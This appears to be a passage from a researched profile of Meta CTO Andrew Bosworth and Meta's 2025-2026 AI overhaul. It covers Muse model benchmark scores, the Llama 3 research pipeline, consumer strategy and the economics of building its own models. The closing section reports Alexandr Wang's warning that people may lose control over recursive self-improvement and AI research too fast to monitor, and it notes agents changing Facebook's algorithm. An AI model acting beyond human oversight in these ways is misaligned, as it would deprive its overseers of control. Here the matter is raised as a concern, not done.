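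Several more models followed. The July and September scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), and the October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

| Model | Date in 2026 | Index score | Rivals' scores at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 52 | Three models ahead |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60; GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
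| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 61 (62 for a limited preview) | Claude Fable 5.1: 66; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |

The scores in the column are not all directly comparable because the scale changed. By July, Artificial Analysis was giving the original Muse Spark 43 points instead of 52, so version 1.1's score of 51 was an eight-point improvement rather than a one-point drop. GPT-5.4 scored 51 on the later scale, which makes the first Muse Spark look further behind the leaders than it did in April.

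The September figures are fairer to compare because they put several versions on one scale. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53 and Claude Fable 5, the leader in July, scored 62. By September Muse Spark 1.3 had reached 61, while the new leader, Claude Fable 5.1, had 66. Meta had cut its gap from nine points to five in two months. Artificial Analysis wrote that Meta had reached the frontier, about fourteen months after Zuckerberg set himself a target of "the next year or so". Muse Spark 1.3 was also cheap to run, at $0.55 per test task compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is especially useful to a company that wants to offer AI to billions of people.

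On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it promoted as small enough to run on a personal computer. The model has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and anyone can download and modify it under the Apache licence. With this release, Meta went back to sharing a model openly while keeping its strongest ones closed.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the October models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as state of the art for "personal and professional agentic tasks". In Chen's figures, Muse Wonder Full was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and close behind Claude Opus 5.5. The lead over OpenAI lasted five weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the index.

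### Bosworth's new part in the work

In March 2026 Bosworth took over AI for Work, Meta's programme for getting employees to use AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Meta CTO Leads Efforts to Equip Workforce With AI Tools*. He also became responsible for a new organisation that supports the teams building Meta's language models. This was very likely the applied AI engineering unit that Kahn describes. Its head, Maher Saba, came from Reality Labs and reports to Bosworth. According to an internal memo, the unit's job was to build "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging by having one group work on products while Wang pursued longer-term research.

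Meta assigned about 6,500 engineers and product managers to the unit, and some complained that the work was menial. In an internal memo that Wired obtained, Bosworth called the way Meta had introduced the unit "atrocious". Business Today (2026) reported that he also wanted large teams with few or no managers, and working prototypes instead of written plans.

Meta now lists Bosworth as leader of the Agent Transformation Accelerator, the group that spreads AI agents through the company, and says the group is also "accelerating improvements to Meta's core models". Wang still runs MSL, but Bosworth now shares some responsibility for how good its models are. By the time he praised Muse Spark in July 2026, he had a part in the project.

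## Bosworth's 2026 account of why Meta rebuilt its AI work

Bosworth gave his fullest explanation of the overhaul on the Big Technology podcast on 8 July 2026. The host, Alex Kantrowitz, said people in the industry had long believed that a company needed plenty of computing power and very good researchers to build a leading model. He asked why Meta, which had both, didn't have one. Bosworth added "great data" to the list and said Meta had that too. He attributed the problem to how Meta had used its research two years earlier.

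### How Llama 3 used up the ideas for Llama 4

As Kantrowitz records it, Bosworth's account starts with how a lab divides its work. Some people build a base model, others improve it in small steps, and a third group explores entirely new strategies, which he called "pathfinding". Pathfinding does little for the model a company is about to release, but later models depend on it.

Meta upset this arrangement with Llama 3, which it released in 2024. Bosworth said that to make the model as good as possible, the company "pulled forward all the future bets" and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". Llama 3 was a success, and Meta did not notice the damage to its pipeline. When it began building Llama 4, it had no exploratory work left to draw on, while other labs still did. He said Meta had fallen behind on two techniques, reasoning and mixture of experts.

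A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, so it can use more computing time on harder questions. It learns this largely in post-training, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, seven months before Llama 4. Meta had no comparable model until it released Muse Spark in April 2026.

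Mixture of experts is a technique that reduces the computation needed to run a large model. In an ordinary language model, all the parameters take part in producing every word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time, so it can hold far more knowledge than a 17-billion-parameter model while doing a similar amount of calculation per word. Llama 4 did use the technique, but Meta was late to adopt it. The French company Mistral had released a well-known mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, before Llama 3 came out.

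The release dates therefore fit Bosworth's story, but he did not explain why FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, had nothing ready for Llama 4. FAIR was more than ten years old and its job was to explore new approaches. Bosworth mentioned it only as evidence of how long Meta had been working on AI. His statement in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), a condensed transcript of the podcast, that Meta drew all of its research into Llama 3 may explain this. If that included FAIR's research, Meta had no separate work to draw on for Llama 4.

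He also said that Meta had not been focused enough, and that AI was "one of our bets" until Llama 4 and became "foundational to the entire company" afterwards. But in 2023 he told Nikkei Asia that AI was probably where he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending the most time, according to Fox Business' *Facebook chief Zuckerberg consumed by race to launch AI*. Meta's top executives were therefore clearly interested in AI before Llama 3. The change in 2025 was more likely in how much money Zuckerberg was willing to commit and how closely he managed the work.

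### How Zuckerberg and Wang tell it

Bosworth apologized for the cliché and said Zuckerberg "went founder mode", Silicon Valley slang for when a founder personally handles details that a chief executive would normally delegate. Here that meant obtaining computing power and recruiting researchers.

*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts Zuckerberg and Wang's own version, which they gave in October 2026 on *Cheeky Pint*, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Soon after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg messaged Wang on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. In it, he recommended "talent density", meaning a small team of only excellent people, and a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was unhappy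 with Meta's trajectory with Llama 4 and was prepared to rebuild the team.

He had described the problem similarly a year earlier in an interview with Alex Heath. In *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, an article in Heath's newsletter Sources, Zuckerberg says he wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole project in their heads, with few managers and more computing power per researcher than at any other lab.

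Bosworth, Zuckerberg and Wang all date the change to Llama 4, but they blame somewhat different things. In Bosworth's account, Meta made a bad decision about research, and the same people might have done better with more time to explore. Zuckerberg and Wang put much more weight on who was on the team. Bosworth's version is more tactful towards the people who built Llama 4.

Hiring from rivals made sense on either view. Most of the researchers Zuckerberg named in his June 2025 memo had worked on reasoning models, so Meta was hiring people with experience of the exploratory work it had skipped. But new staff alone would not stop the company from using up its future ideas again. Zuckerberg's decision to give the new lab no deadlines addresses that danger more directly.

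The small team also relies on Bosworth's applied AI unit of thousands of engineers, which produces training data, the ingredient he had added to Kantrowitz's list. Late in the podcast he defended a programme in which Meta records employees' keystrokes and trains its models on how they work. According to the summary published with *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, he called the idea "genius" because it captures the long tail of human behaviour, the many unusual tasks that rarely appear in ordinary training data. He also acknowledged that Meta had communicated its changes badly.

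### Personal superintelligence as a product

Bosworth told Kantrowitz that a company must connect a leading model to a product, distribution and a good consumer experience. "The model itself isn't the value," he said. He expected people would soon stop caring whether they were using version 4.7 or 4.8 of a model, just as they don't care which database a website uses.

He also thought the idea of a single model that is best at everything had died around the time of Llama 3. Programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model use tools and carry out long tasks, can pass different parts of a job to different models. A company therefore wants one very intelligent, expensive model that it can use sparingly and train cheaper models from. Bosworth still expected models to become more intelligent as computing power grew, but he said that "human tasks don't have infinite intelligence demands"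 and that conventional levels of intelligence are enough for many of them.

That is surprising from an executive whose company says it is building superintelligence, but it makes sense if the emphasis in "personal superintelligence" is on "personal". Bosworth described the goal as "tremendous, specific capability" for Meta's products, from a system with a better chance than almost anyone of understanding its user. For example, an assistant might already know that someone is training for a race and consider that when helping with their nutrition. He wanted to tell an AI agent to get him the same toast he has every day, without installing an app for his toaster.

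Part of this strategy goes back to the June 2025 staff meeting at which Bosworth criticised Altman. Cox told employees there that Meta AI had a billion monthly users but that they used it much less deeply than people used ChatGPT. Digitpatrox reports that Cox put the separate Meta AI app at only 450,000 daily users, many of whom were using it to manage their Ray-Ban glasses. Meta usually starts trying to make money from a product when it reaches a billion users, as Sherwood News pointed out, so shallow use was a commercial problem. Cox said Meta would concentrate on entertainment, connection with friends and "how people live their lives", rather than go "right after ChatGPT" by helping people write work emails.

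Bosworth made the same distinction a year later. He said Anthropic, and increasingly OpenAI, were pursuing business customers because "that's where the money is", while Meta's major focus was "100%" on helping consumers in their lives. Meta can afford this choice because advertising already funds the company. But the distinction soon became less clear. The Muse agent, which Meta launched in September 2026, can connect to Meta's tools for running a business and buying advertisements, and Meta promoted October's Muse Wonder for professional tasks as well as personal ones.

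Bosworth acknowledged that the consumer product would be hard to build. He had built an agent for himself and his wife in a WhatsApp chat, but she never used it. She asked him to do things instead, and he went to the agent. He found such agents powerful but hard to build and maintain, and said they "drift over time". A better interface would help with some of this, but drift is at least partly a weakness of the models. It suggests that a dependable personal agent needs more intelligence than many of its small tasks require.

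His comparison with competitors was less convincing. He said most of them, naming Apple, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had only one of the four pieces. But Google has leading models and distributes them through Search, Android and YouTube, and OpenAI has a leading model and a consumer product that Cox admitted people used more deeply than Meta's.

### Why pay for a model that Meta could rent?

If good models are available to rent and consumers won't care which one they use, Meta's spending is hard to understand. Kantrowitz suggested a cheaper route, noting that Apple had based its new Siri on a version of Google's Gemini for what he recalled as about a billion dollars. At that price, Meta could have paid for 14 such deals with the money it spent on its Scale stake. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, also count the researchers' pay and accelerated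 data-centre construction among Meta's costs.

Bosworth replied that Meta's staff do use rented models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some development work, and he saw no reason not to. Having its own model as well keeps Meta from depending on competitors and limits "how much rent somebody can charge you". If a supplier charges $10 for work that Meta's own model could do almost as well for $6, the supplier cannot keep its price far above $6 for long, because Meta would switch, so Meta saves money even on the models it continues to rent.

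The savings could be large. Meta launched Muse with a free weekly allowance of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. If a supplier charged an average of $1 per million tokens, each person who used it all would cost Meta $100 a week. People downloaded the app about 2.5 million times in its first two weeks, and that many users at the limit would cost $13 billion a year. Most people will use far less, and Meta still has to pay for chips and electricity when it runs its own model. But it wants billions of users, and relying entirely on rented models would mean paying a rival's profit margin on all of them.

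The bargaining argument has a weakness as a justification for the hiring. A company needs only a competitive model to negotiate, and the best freely downloadable models already give it some leverage. Meta could run one of those without hiring anyone to develop it. Its own model improves its bargaining position only to the extent that it is better or cheaper than the free ones.

Zuckerberg gave a stronger reason on *Cheeky Pint*. He said Meta was training its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents", with a mix of skills chosen for its products. Wang had focused from the start on making the models good with images and video as well as text, because people use Meta's services for these. A supplier that sells to everyone has little reason to build a model around one customer's needs. The podcast's makers titled a chapter of the episode "Why the model is the product", which is nearly the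 opposite of Bosworth's view.

Another defence of the pay, which Bosworth did not make, is that it is small compared with Meta's capital spending. Thirty researchers at $75 million a year, the average for the largest reported offers to OpenAI staff, would cost $2.25 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the $130 billion to $145 billion that Meta expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. A company that is buying that many chips and data centres anyway can reasonably pay heavily for people who can use them well.

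This shifts the doubt from the salaries to the spending on data centres. Zuckerberg recalled that late in 2025, before he had seen the new models, he was about to commit "like $100 billion or $200 billion" and asked Wang if he was sure it would work. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times. Witman reports that Wang remembered her saying, "I really need to impress on you that this model has to work." Bosworth could agree with her, since he thinks a good model is necessary, though not enough. But he also describes models as something people can simply rent, which makes Meta's bet sound much safer than it sounded to Li.

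Bosworth's best commercial argument was that people would be reluctant to replace an AI that had become part of their lives. He compared this to replacing a human assistant, since a new one takes time to learn how an employer works. Being early could then be worth a great deal, which would help explain why Meta paid so much to catch up quickly. But the same reluctance would protect any rival whose assistant people had adopted first, and it is unclear how much a loyal user will be worth. In September 2026, Zuckerberg was still describing plans to take a small cut of the transactions Muse carries out and to sell subscriptions to heavy users.

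### Safety, control and merging with AI

Bosworth makes superintelligence sound fairly safe because he mostly means a capable assistant. Others at Meta use the word for something much bigger. In Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether superintelligence became a tool for empowering people or "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society".

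When Bosworth explained to Kantrowitz why Meta had rebuilt its AI work and what it wanted to make, he did not mention the possibility of people losing control of AI, and Kantrowitz did not ask about it. Kantrowitz's closest question was about merging with AI. Bosworth had said in an earlier interview that he would not do that, but Kantrowitz thought his talk of getting thoughts into a computer and back again sounded very similar to merging.

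Bosworth said he had not changed his mind and still wanted "a very clear separation". His aim was a higher "bit rate", meaning a faster flow of information between a person and a machine. QR codes already raise it by sparing people from typing web addresses, and autocorrect does so by removing errors. An AI that understands ordinary language and can see its user's surroundings would raise it much more. He said the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart believed people had to "merge with computers in some way", and he called AI "exactly that kind of thing". This is hard to reconcile with the separation he had just insisted on. He seems to accept much closer cooperation with machines as long as the person remains distinct, but he did not say how to tell when a person no longer is.

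Bosworth discussed the risk that AI companions might replace human company. He said he tried not to judge how people use technology, and predicted that AI would free up time for the overwhelming majority of people to spend with those they love. As evidence, he cited his own experience of spending less time at a computer. He expected tastes to vary on how human-like companions should be, and said "the market will deliver that".

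His earlier statements mostly favoured speed. In 2023, after an open letter backed by Elon Musk called for a pause in advanced AI research, Bosworth said Meta would not pause, Fox Business reported. A 2025 report by the investment firm BOND cited him as calling AI "our space race" and describing China as highly capable. He may have opposed a pause because he thought it would let a rival get ahead.

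He returned to the subject in March 2025 on *Possible*, a podcast hosted by Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger. According to EMARKETER's *Meta CTO says Google, Amazon could fall behind in AI race*, his position was that companies wanting to dominate AI must move fast and break things rather than slow down to evaluate risks. He also thought Google's business model might hold it back while Meta stayed nimble. Llama 4 disappointed people a few weeks later, and by July 2026 Meta was renting models from Google, among other companies. EMARKETER's summary is only a few sentences long and may make him sound more careless than he was. The topic list in Possible's *Andrew Bosworth on AI, wearables, and mixed reality* (2025) includes almost five minutes on how to ensure that AI innovation is used for good.

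Wang was much more pessimistic on 22 November 2026, shortly after an Anthropic employee published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with Claude. The hypothesis had long been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Wang wrote on X that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, or over an AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, reports Wang's concern that such systems would do research faster than people could understand or monitor.

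Wang criticised people in the industry for treating this future as inevitable and said that everyone should have "greater agency and empowerment", but he did not conclude that Meta should stop. In a later post, quoted in Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026), he said that Meta was investing more in safety every day and that Zuckerberg had asked all labs, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve people and not for recursive self-improvement.

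This concerns Bosworth's own work, because his group spreads AI agents through Meta and helps improve its main models. In 2025 Zuckerberg described an early case of AI improving Meta's products, where a team had turned a version of Llama 4 into an agent that changed part of the Facebook algorithm. He said such changes would get a mid-level engineer promoted. Such work is far from the unconstrained process Wang described, but it raises the question of how much Meta should let its agents do without people checking. Bosworth does not appear to have responded publicly to Wang's warning, and Giella quotes no reaction from him.
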